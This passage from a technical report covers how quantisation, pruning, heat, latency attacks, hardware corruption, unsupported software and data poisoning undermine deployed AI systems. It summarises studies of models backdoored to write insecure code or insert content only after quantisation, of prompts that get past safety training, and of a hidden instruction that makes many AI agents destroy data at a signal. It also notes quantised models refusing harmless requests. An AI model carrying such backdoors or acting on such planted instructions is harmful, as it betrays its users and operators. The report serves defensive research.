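The rounding error is at most half a step, but one large weight makes the steps larger for all the others. At 4 bits, every weight below about 0.07 in this example becomes zero. Most programs therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own step size. In a group whose largest weight is 0.42, the step is 0.06 and the weight of 0.2 becomes 0.18.

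Two models with the same number of bits per weight can still differ because programs round the weights differently. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, run sample text through the model and try to keep the rounding from changing its results. The bitsandbytes library needs no sample text. It spaces the 16 values available to a 4-bit weight unevenly to suit the usual distribution of weights. The llama.cpp program, popular on personal computers, has a 4-bit setting called Q4_K_M that can store important weights more accurately.

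### Pruning and its effect on small groups

Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, and stores only the rest. It saves time only if the chip and the software can skip the zeros.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) is an early study of how pruning affects small groups. After the researchers removed 95% of a classifier's weights, its accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. In relative terms, the error rate rose by 8% in the least affected subgroup and by 49% in the most affected one. In the most affected subgroup, it rose from 2.50% to about 3.7%, and false positives doubled. No group's error rate rose by more than about 2 percentage points, a smaller change than the relative figures suggest.

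The averaging that lets a model neglect a group that makes up 5% of the cases helps explain this. A weight that matters only for a small group hardly affects the average loss, so removing it seems to do little harm. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) finds that a network with fewer weights gradually loses its ability to ignore irrelevant properties such as the angle of an object. More of the errors then fall on people whose pictures are unusual in such ways. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) offers criteria for identifying individual images at risk, so that a developer can check them before releasing the pruned model.

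### Languages and long inputs

Quantisation also affects some users more than others. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, gave Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models a ten-choice exam in eight languages, before and after 4-bit quantisation with bitsandbytes. These are some of the scores for two sizes of Gemma 4:

| Language | Smaller model (E2B), 16 bits | Larger model (E4B), 16 bits | Larger model (E4B), 4 bits |
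|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Russian | 51.4% | 58.5% | 52.9% |
| Arabic | 36.9% | 48.6% | 37.2% |
| Hindi | 49.2% | 56.8% | 52.9% |
| Swahili | 35.9% | 49.2% | 42.0% |

The larger Gemma lost 4.3 points in English and 11.4 in Arabic. However, a model's weaknesses are hard to predict. The larger Qwen lost only 2.7 points in Arabic and none in English, while the smaller Qwen fell from 23.6% to 7.5% in Russian. That is below the 10% expected from guessing, because the model often no longer gave a permitted answer. Soualhi had switched off the models' reasoning mode; leaving it on might have recovered some of the losses.

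Soualhi's scores suggest that a developer short of memory is usually better off compressing a larger model than using a smaller one uncompressed. Across the two model families and eight languages, the compressed larger model scored higher in 15 of 16 cases, even though its weights need only about half as much memory, judging by the models' nominal sizes.

Quantisation also reduces translation quality more for some languages than for others. Marie and Fujita quantised Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with bitsandbytes and scored its translations into English with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. The score fell by 0.3 points for translations from French and by 9.7 points for translations from Malayalam, which the model does not officially support. COMET scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, but differences in scale alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

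Models run at low precision can also struggle with long inputs. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested how well Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 could find facts hidden in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The losses at 4 bits grew with the length of the text. With bitsandbytes, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points on a multilingual version of the test, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5-72B lost nothing. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that larger models generally tolerate 4 bits better, but Llama-3.1-70B was an exception.

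Compression can hurt common cases more than rare ones. When Mekala and colleagues asked models for biographies, compressing the models to 4 bits lowered scores most for very well-known people, by up to 3.7 points. Even before compression, the models produced so few correct facts about obscure people that those scores had less room to fall.

### Is 8-bit quantisation harmless?

Most studies find little or no loss of accuracy at 8 bits. The five models with 8-bit results in the survey by Kadvani and colleagues lost at most 0.77 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The losses with 4-bit integers were 0.43 to 1.43 points on MMLU and up to about 4 points on school mathematics. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* cites more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models by Kurtic and colleagues, who found no measurable loss with 8-bit floating-point numbers and a loss of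 1–3% with 8-bit integers.

Scores on small tests are too imprecise to identify the better method. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). For a model that solves 55% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, that is about 3.9 points. The published changes on this test range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 6, and Kadvani and colleagues conclude that these results cannot show which method is better.

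Results at 8 bits are not always good. In *OWL* (2025), a test of how well models recall books, Llama-3.1-70B lost up to 25 points on translated passages at 8 bits but stayed close to its original score at 4 bits. Mekala and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of the same model lost 11.1 points when judging claims about novels. Both 8-bit versions used 8-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate results, so a defect in that kind of build could explain the losses, but neither study tested this.

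*Compress and Forget* (2026) found a more general weakness in models' ability to recall information when similar, earlier information competes with it. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 to 2.4 points at 4 bits, but on the hardest questions the odds of an error rose by a factor of 2.6 to 20. At 8 bits, those odds rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 in two of the three models. An 8-bit version is therefore a sensible first choice when it fits in memory, but it still needs testing on the task it will do.

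### Changes in what a model refuses

A compressed model can keep its general ability and still lose some of its safety training. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In 7 of the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, the main measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. In the 8-bit versions, refusals changed by at most 2.6 points.

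These models were small, with at most about 7 billion weights. A language model judged their answers. A second judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of the answers it rechecked and confirmed all the dangerous cases.

Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. In Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of prompts designed to get around its safety training, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. On a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content more often than the original, in 24.2% of cases instead of 18.0%. No 8-bit copy showed a significant change.

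Kadadekar had found that two 4-bit versions of the same Llama model had refusal rates over 20 points lower. Differences in the prompts and in the quantisation programs may explain the disagreement. Kaya's control experiments support the explanation based on quantisation programs. Random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding errors, had almost no effect on average, while reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the change in behaviour. The effect thus depends on exactly how a program rounds, which an attacker can exploit.

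A few changed answers don't prove harm, though. In one test, even Kaya's 8-bit copies received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out. A developer has to compare the overall rates for the original and the copy on the same few hundred prompts.

### Answers that come too late

A correct answer is useless to a controller if it arrives too late to act on. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second and the car's computer needs 40 milliseconds to process each one. The computer can process only 25 a second, so after 10 seconds 50 pictures are waiting and the newest will wait 2 seconds to be processed. At 50 km/h the car travels about 28 metres in that time. Discarding old pictures prevents the queue, but the computer still processes only 25 of the 30 pictures taken each second.

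A device that meets its deadlines when cool can miss them when hot, because chips lower their clock speed to avoid overheating. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, ran the same 4-bit model 20 times in a row on four devices in a room at about 22 °C.

| Device | Change in speed | Sustained speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | Lost about 40% within three runs | 23.7 |
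| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | Lost about 15% over 20 runs | About 10 |
| Laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | Steady | 131.7 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H AI chip | Steady | 6.9 |

The laptop stayed fast but used 12% of its battery in about six minutes. The Raspberry Pi drew less than 2 watts and never slowed down, so a slower device can be the better choice where predictable timing matters more than speed.

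Many devices work in hot places, such as a car boot, which can reach 61–80 °C in direct sunlight, according to Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*. They ran a language model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, in a chamber at 48 °C. The first lasting cut in clock speed came after 22 minutes, so a five-minute test would have missed the slowdown. From minute 45 to minute 150, users would have waited 2.43 times as long for the first token as before the slowdown, although later tokens took only 1.11 times as long.

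The paper's own system predicts the temperature and reduces the load before the hardware has to. At 65 °C, it missed its response-time targets on 5.7% of requests, compared with 12.3% for the best alternative tested.

Long sessions can cause problems besides overheating. *HybridInfer* (2026) reports that a language model on a phone crashed under sustained use, and failed in the same way when the phone was cool. Judging from the crash logs, the likely cause was the software that runs models on the phone's graphics chip.

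### Inputs built to cost the most computation

Attackers can cause delays with sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use as much computation or energy as possible. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that sponge examples in the first paper on them raised the energy use and response time of language-processing models about thirtyfold. One input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds.

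These attacks need a step whose use of time or energy depends on the content of the input. A language model uses more of both with every token it produces, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a harmless-looking prompt that made a model produce tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Some chips save energy by skipping zeros, so an input that produces fewer zeros makes them use more energy. Ordinary GPUs generally don't skip zeros, so they are less exposed to this version of the attack.

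Many programs that detect objects in pictures first generate a large number of boxes around possible objects, then compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. This can take about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. An attacker can add a pattern to the scene that produces thousands of false boxes. The final result may still be correct, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy will not detect the attack.

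An attack that slows one step often slows the whole system by a smaller proportion. If tracking takes 5 of 50 milliseconds and becomes four times slower, the total rises to 65 milliseconds, which matters only if the deadline is shorter. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked the program that follows objects from one picture to the next, on the same type of Jetson computer. A realistic attack slowed this program considerably but the complete system only modestly. The trackers most exposed to the attack missed no deadlines, and sustained misses occurred only in a stress test with stronger changes to the pictures. However, *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) cites an attack called SlowTrack that raised the crash rate of vehicles to 95%, presumably in simulated driving.

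Poisoned training can make a model use more energy and time on every input, even when the input contains no special pattern. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes this attack and a remedy in which the victim trains the model further to use less energy while keeping its accuracy.

Gu and colleagues recommend a work budget, which limits how much work may enter a computationally demanding step. For example, a detector might compare at most 500 boxes. Limiting the number of output boxes would not help, because the program would already have made the comparisons. However, false boxes could fill a work budget and exclude the box around a real pedestrian.

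### Sensors and missing safeguards on small devices

Small devices often spend years outdoors, where dirt and scratches blur a camera's pictures and its colours may slowly drift. The model then receives inputs unlike its training data and can become much less accurate. For example, the classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues tested became much less accurate on heavily pixelated pictures. A device can detect some of this wear by periodically photographing a fixed pattern or by comparing two sensors that face the same scene. Cleaning or replacing the sensor is usually better than retraining, because a model trained on pictures from a dirty lens may do worse after someone cleans it.

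Safeguards use memory and power that the model also needs. On a device with 8 GB of memory, a 4-bit model with 7 billion weights leaves 4.5 GB free. Adding a second model of the same size to check its answers would leave only 1 GB for the operating system and everything else. Doing each calculation twice to catch hardware errors would roughly double the energy used for computing.

An iPhone app cannot read the power use of individual parts and gets only a coarse signal of how hot the phone is. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) found that this signal took 26 minutes to return to normal after training stopped, more than four times as long as the phone's speed took to recover. An app that relied on the signal would keep delaying work long after the phone had regained its speed.

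Updates need spare storage, because a device should keep the old model until the new one has passed its tests. Without room for both, it cannot easily go back if the new one fails. Updates also need a connection, and downloading 3.5 GB at 10 megabits a second takes about 47 minutes, which may be impractical for a battery-powered sensor.

### Testing, training and a safe fallback

The buyer of a compressed model needs test results for that exact version, measured on the device that will run it, once that device has warmed up. Such results are rare. Among the sources Kadvani and colleagues examined, only one measured both the speed and the accuracy of the same version, and none reported a standard error. A hospital's test results should include separate scores for small patient groups and for each language its staff use.

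Developers can also train a model to tolerate rounding. In quantisation-aware training, the program computes the loss with rounded weights but adjusts a more precise copy, so it can find weights that still work after rounding. This is difficult for large language models, according to Marie and Fujita, and most developers round the weights after training instead. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI used a 4-bit format for many of the weights during post-training. The published model has 20.9 billion weights in a file of about 14 GB, and users do not have to compress it.

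Repairs after quantisation help less. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, added a small correction for each language to 3-bit models. For languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, the corrections reversed 70–83% of the rise in perplexity but recovered only 17–28% of the lost accuracy on exam questions. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) found that choosing the rounding with sample text in several languages, rather than English alone, lowered perplexity slightly, from 14.88 to 14.64. Marie and Fujita saw almost no benefit from this for translation at 4 bits, but a clearer one at 2 bits.

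Since no test covers every condition, a device also needs a defined fallback for when it gets too hot, the model responds late or the pictures are unusable. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests switching to a smaller model or producing shorter answers once the device reaches a set temperature. The smaller model needs its own tests, and enough free memory to load when the device is already overloaded. The device can also send the work to a server if it has a connection.

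When a model doesn't finish in time, the safest fallback is sometimes one that uses no model. For example, a portable X-ray machine could mark the image "not analysed" and put it in the radiologist's ordinary queue. A separate timer should trigger this fallback, because a program that has stopped responding cannot report that it is late.

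## How the causes combine

Faults in data, software and hardware often combine, and together they can cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. A timer meant to trigger a fallback, for example, cannot do so if it runs on the same chip as the model and that chip stops. Sometimes no single part appears to have failed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows.

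### Evidence for links and for whole chains

Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that evidence for every link in such a chain does not establish the whole chain. He grades each link separately as a controlled experiment, an observation on a real system, a confirmed incident or a hypothesis. A chain of laboratory results remains a scenario until somebody observes it from end to end. He studies an attack in which a hidden instruction reaches many AI agents and later makes them destroy data at a signal. He found published evidence for the separate parts, but no public record of the complete chain up to 5 August 2026.

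The same rule gives these results for five combinations of causes:

| Combination | Documented in service | Shown only in experiments | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware damages data | A defective processor made files disappear at Meta | | A model trained on the remaining files has a gap |
| Old hardware pins old software | A board on sale until 2027 cannot run fixed versions of PyTorch | | An attacker uses a known flaw to take over such a board |
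| A software flaw exposes data and weights | Attackers took control of a server that labels images and trains models | Small amounts of poison change a model | Intruders poison a model on such a server |
| A model turns harmful when quantised | No known case | Several attacks on language models | Somebody publishes such a model for others to use |
| Retraining admits new poison | Spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter | Poison added partway through training plants a backdoor | Frequent retraining raises an attacker's chance of success |

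### Faulty hardware that damages data

The best-documented case comes from Facebook, now Meta. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes a system that stored compressed files and decompressed them on request. Before decompressing a file, the program calculated its size and skipped the file if the result was zero, because a valid file with contents never has a size of zero.

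For some files the answer was wrongly zero, so the program never wrote them to the decompressed database. Applications that had these files on their lists could not find them, and the query system eventually reported a critical loss of data.

The engineers traced the problem to core 59 of one machine's processor. When this core calculated 1.1⁵³ and dropped the decimals, it returned 0 instead of 156. For 1.1⁵², it correctly returned 142. Neither the machine's logs nor its health monitoring showed anything unusual.

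Skipping empty files is sensible and does no harm on a healthy processor, but here the processor miscalculated a file's size as zero, so the program skipped it. Comparing the number of files before and after decompression would have revealed the loss, but a hash check on the decompressed database would not, because a file that the program never wrote has no hash.

The errors were also consistent, with the core getting 1.1⁶⁸ wrong every time and 1.1⁷⁸ right every time. If such a core prepared a training set, it could repeatedly drop files of certain sizes. Images from one type of X-ray machine often have similar sizes, so most of the losses could fall on one group of patients. This effect on training data is an inference, since Dixit and colleagues describe a database system and report no effect on any model. One core in a large cluster would also handle only a small share of the files, so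 the losses would matter mainly for groups that were already rare.

Such defects are uncommon but not extremely rare. Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of defective processors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports a rate of about one machine in 1,000. It also summarises a study of stored data at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where researchers wrote about 97 petabytes to 3,000 machines in 2007 and detected 500 errors, or one for every 194 terabytes. At that rate, a hospital with a few terabytes of images may never see an error, but a developer who repeatedly copies petabytes of web data should expect several.

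The other study covered 1.53 million disk drives in NetApp storage systems over 41 months and found more than 400,000 blocks of data that did not match their checksums. The disk controllers missed about 30,000 of these, which were found only when a background program reread the disks. If nothing rereads stored data, errors can therefore still be there when the next training run uses it.

### Old hardware that cannot run fixed software

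The Jetson Nano is a small Nvidia computer with a GPU, designed to run AI models inside cameras, robots and similar devices. In *Jetson Nano and Jetson Xavier announcements*, Nvidia extended sales of the production module by two years, to January 2027. But Nvidia has also announced that JetPack 4.6.6 is the final release of the only software series it recommends for the Nano, and that users will receive no more critical updates.

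Each layer of that software limits the one above it:

| Layer | Version on the Nano | What newer software requires |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Ubuntu 18.04 with Linux kernel 4.9 | JetPack 5 or 6, which Nvidia recommends only for newer boards |
| CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs | 10.2 | Version 11 for PyTorch 2.0 and later |
| Python | 3.6 | Version 3.7 for PyTorch 1.11 and later |
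| PyTorch | 1.10, the last version Nvidia built for JetPack 4 | Version 2.6.0 or 2.10.0 to fix known flaws |

The operating-system versions come from Nvidia's driver page, and the last PyTorch version comes from Nvidia's *PyTorch for Jetson*. The CUDA and Python requirements come from Qengineering, which publishes PyTorch builds for the Nano. An owner could install a newer Python and spend hours compiling PyTorch for it. The CUDA limit is harder to get around because, according to Qengineering, the Nano's GPU is incompatible with CUDA 11 at a low level. Running a newer PyTorch on the board's CPU would mean giving up the GPU.

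The missing fixes concern model files. PyTorch 2.6.0 repaired the flaw from April 2025 that let a file run code in the restricted loading mode. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another flaw in the same mode, which lets a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The flaw was published on 27 January 2026 with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. According to NixOS's security tracker, version 2.10.0 fixes it.

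Both advisories cover older versions of PyTorch, but the Nano's problem is worse than they describe. PyTorch introduced the restricted mode in version 1.13, so a program using version 1.10 cannot switch it on. Any pickle file the program opens can run code, because the pickle format was designed to allow it.

Suppose a clinic uses a Nano in a portable scanner that downloads a new model every few months. An attacker who can replace the file on the download server can control the scanner. The clinic may not notice, because the board works as well as it did when new. Nvidia says existing applications will continue to function.

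The clinic can still convert each model on a supported computer to a format that contains no instructions, and set the scanner to accept only files that the developer has signed. Nvidia also names two companies that maintain the old kernel for a fee or by agreement. This helps with flaws in the operating system but does not make the GPU compatible with CUDA 11. The easiest precaution for buyers is to ask before the purchase how long the software will receive fixes, as well as how long the board will be on sale.

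### Software flaws that expose data and weights

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker using comments on public web pages would have to try to post about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into a training corpus. An intruder with write access to the training server can copy the documents there directly, and can do so after the developer's filters have run.

The break-in through MONAI Label gave attackers this kind of access. They had full control of a university's server and could have changed labels, edited weights or replaced a finished model, but it is not known whether they did. The attackers who broke into Ray clusters could have done similar damage, but they are only known to have mined cryptocurrency and searched for passwords, which are quicker ways to make money than poisoning a classifier.

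An intruder who edited the weights directly would also avoid the uncertainty of training. The attack would not depend on how many poisoned examples the training data contained or whether someone later cleaned it.

Patching the software fixes the flaw that let an intruder in, but it doesn't restore any model weights the intruder altered. If the intruder changed the training data instead, retraining on that data will reproduce the damage. The operator needs a copy of the weights or data from before the break-in, and if patching is slow, the last such copy may be deleted before the flaw is fixed. Healthcare organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw on CISA's list, according to Paubox. If a hospital keeps backups for 30 days and an intruder entered 43 days ago, every backup dates from after the break-in.

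Matsuoka adds that the intruder's stolen credentials may also work on the backups. The operator should therefore keep at least one copy of the data and weights where the training server's accounts cannot change it, and keep it there for longer than it usually takes to install a fix.

### Models that turn harmful when quantised

A developer might test a published model thoroughly and then quantise it to fit on a smaller machine. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can take advantage of this sequence. They built language models that behaved normally at full precision but, once quantised with standard methods, wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker into their answers or refused harmless requests.

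A follow-up, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), extended the attack to GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp. The researchers tested three models and nine ways of storing the weights. The difference between the quantised and full-precision versions reached 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusals of harmless requests. The same group later obtained similar results with pruning in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025).

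Testing the published file cannot reveal the problem, because that file behaves well. Checking a hash or signature does not help either, since the user has exactly the file the attacker published. The person who quantises the file accidentally completes the attack without adding anything malicious.

Harmful behaviour after quantisation is weak evidence of an attack. Kadadekar found that several models refused far fewer harmful requests after quantisation, though nobody had tampered with them. A developer cannot tell from the test score whether malice or ordinary rounding caused such a drop. In either case, the first step is to test the exact version that will run and reject it if it fails.

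### Retraining that lets in new poison

Because spam changes, operators retrain spam filters on recent messages and users' reports, which spammers can also submit. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that groups of spammers had reported large numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts of this kind against Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts are good evidence that attackers target retraining, but they do not show that the filter got worse.

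More rounds of retraining give an attacker more chances. If a poisoned batch has a 2% chance of getting past the checks in each round, and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* rounds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

Over five years, this comes to about 10% with yearly retraining and 70% with monthly retraining. The rounds are unlikely to be fully independent, because the operator probably uses the same checks each time. An attacker who gets past them in January can use the same method again in February, and one whose method fails may never get through.

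Small amounts of poisoned data can also add up. If the developer keeps old data and an attacker slips in 25 documents a month, the training set will contain 250 after ten months, though no single month's additions would look suspicious. If the backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training set, the growing amount of clean data gives little protection.

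A model's own output can have a similar effect without an attacker. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, give the hypothetical example of a medical model whose reports enter the next training set and introduce its biases there. In experiments, He and colleagues did produce such a loop.

Retraining less often would reduce these risks but bring back drift. An operator who keeps retraining can still make poisoning harder by holding new data for a few weeks before using it, limiting how much any one account can contribute, and starting each round from a trusted model instead of last month's. The delay means the model will always be a few weeks out of date.

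### How one cause can look like another

Suppose the loss jumps during a training run. The cause could be a damaged batch of data, a software bug or a faulty chip. Engineers can go back to a checkpoint from before the jump and change one thing at a time:

| Test | Damaged data | Software bug | Faulty chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Jump returns | Jump usually returns | Jump may return |
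| Use other machines | Jump returns | Jump usually returns | Jump disappears |
| Leave out the suspect batch | Jump disappears | Jump may disappear | Jump may disappear |
| Use an older software version | Jump usually returns | Jump disappears if the bug is new | Jump may disappear |

Testing for bad data by leaving out a batch can mislead engineers when the hardware is defective. Core 59, for example, failed only with certain numbers. If those numbers came from one batch, removing it would stop the errors, and engineers would wrongly blame the data. Changing the software can mislead them in the same way, because the new version may use different instructions that avoid the defective circuit, leading them to believe they had fixed a bug.

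Running the same work on other machines is the best way to distinguish a faulty chip from the other two causes. This requires an exact replay, like the kind ByteDance uses.

Even finding the right machine can take a long time. At Facebook, files went missing only occasionally because the work ran in several parallel threads on many machines. Engineers from several teams had to add logging at every step to find the machine. The same inputs failed every time only when the engineers ran the work in a single thread. They then had to search about 430,000 lines of low-level code to find the instructions involved. Dixit and colleagues write that such errors can take months to debug.

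Some failures require two causes. For example, training loss might jump because a corrupted image contains pixel values thousands of times too large and a program using a narrow number format does not check for them. Either repairing the image or adding the check prevents the jump, so engineers will probably record whichever problem they fix first as the cause and leave the other in the system. If they blame a chip for every jump they cannot explain, they may also put a poisoned batch back into the training set.

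### When several protections fail together

Engineers usually rely on several protections in the hope that one will work when another fails. A hospital might check the hash of its model's weights, monitor the model's answers and keep a backup. If each protection fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of cases. But all three may depend on one administrator's password. An intruder who has it can change the list of hashes, switch off the monitor and overwrite the backup. Engineers call such an event or condition a common cause.

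Let *c* be the probability of the shared condition, which disables everything, and let *q* be the probability that each protection fails for its own reasons when that condition is absent. With *k* protections,

P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *qᵏ*

If the shared condition makes all three protections fail and is present 5% of the time, each protection fails 10% of the time overall when *q*, its chance of failing without the condition, is about 5.3%. The chance that all three fail together is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%. That is about 50 times the 0.1% chance for independent failures, although each protection is as reliable as before.

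The table keeps each protection's overall failure rate at 10% and changes only the probability of the shared condition:

| Shared condition present | Three protections all fail | Four protections all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% of the time | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 2% of the time | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 5% of the time | 5.01% | 5.00% |

Adding a fourth protection cuts the risk to a tenth of its previous level if failures are independent, but hardly changes it if the shared condition is present 5% of the time. Halving the probability of that condition would roughly halve the risk. The hospital would therefore reduce its risk more by using a separate account for its backups than by adding another monitor under the same password.

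Common causes are easy to overlook in AI systems because separate products may contain the same model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on one model often failed together, and warns against multiplying their reliabilities without evidence that they fail independently. The warning also applies to the 500 models in Ghitu and Wicker's voting experiment, which all started from one pretrained model. Few operators have the records needed to estimate *c*. If the protections share any dependence of this kind, the simple product gives only the best case.

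Weaknesses can also combine to make a contained problem spread. Suppose each compromised laptop agent compromises an average of 0.6 other laptop agents, and the same rate holds among server agents. Either outbreak would die out on its own. If each compromised agent also compromises an average of 0.5 agents of the other kind, the total is 1.1 and the outbreak grows. Matsuoka's worked example, which also uses invented numbers, gives a growth factor of 1.092. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381.

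### Testing failure analysis on the Jetson Nano

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established way to look for weaknesses before they cause harm. Analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail. For each failure, they record the likely cause, the effect, the signal that would reveal it and the control that would prevent or limit it. Many also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

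*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adapts the method to AI. It sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents with their governance. One incident can involve all four. The paper's summary lists 12 failure modes. One is drift, whose causes include new sensors and new users. A rising error rate on a fixed set of known cases is a signal of drift, and the controls include targeted re-evaluation. Frequency is hard to score because incident reports seldom record how much a system was used, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

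None of the 12 entries fits the Jetson Nano well. The closest is a failure of tools or the environment, with causes such as timeouts and changed interfaces and a signal such as a sudden rise in tool errors. The Nano produces no such signal, since its software stays the same while the list of known flaws grows. An analyst who only worked through the summary would probably miss the problem. The method can still handle it if the analyst adds entries such as these:

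| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board and drivers | No more security fixes | End of support | Supplier's notice | Replacement date set at purchase |
| PyTorch 1.10 | Model file runs code | Fixed versions need newer CUDA | Version check | Conversion on a supported computer |
| Model download | Attacker replaces the file | Weak server security | Invalid signature | Only signed files accepted |

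Lin and Zhang's model has 11 layers, from hardware and power, through system software, AI frameworks, models and data, to monitoring, learning and agents. It focuses on how problems spread between layers. A sensor fault can affect a decision in a higher layer, an agent's decisions can overload the equipment below, and a feedback loop can amplify an error. This model suits the Nano better because it leads the analyst to examine how the board limits the drivers and how the drivers limit PyTorch.

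However, the model's hardware failures are faults such as overheating, flipped bits and worn parts, while the Nano's hardware works as designed. Lin and Zhang list badly timed updates under system software, but not missing ones. Their rising chains begin with a disturbance, whereas the Nano's begins with a limit it already had when it was bought. An analyst using the model would have to record such limits alongside the faults.

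Neither method directly shows which controls are enough. To work that out, Matsuoka uses cut sets, which are combinations of controls that together block every route to the harm. An attacker could reach the clinic's scanner through a malicious model file or through a network flaw in its old operating system. Accepting only signed files blocks only the first route. Taking the scanner off the network blocks the second, but somebody could still load a malicious file from a memory stick. Replacing the board with a supported one and keeping it updated would deal with the known flaws on both routes. Until the clinic can afford that, it needs both of the other controls.
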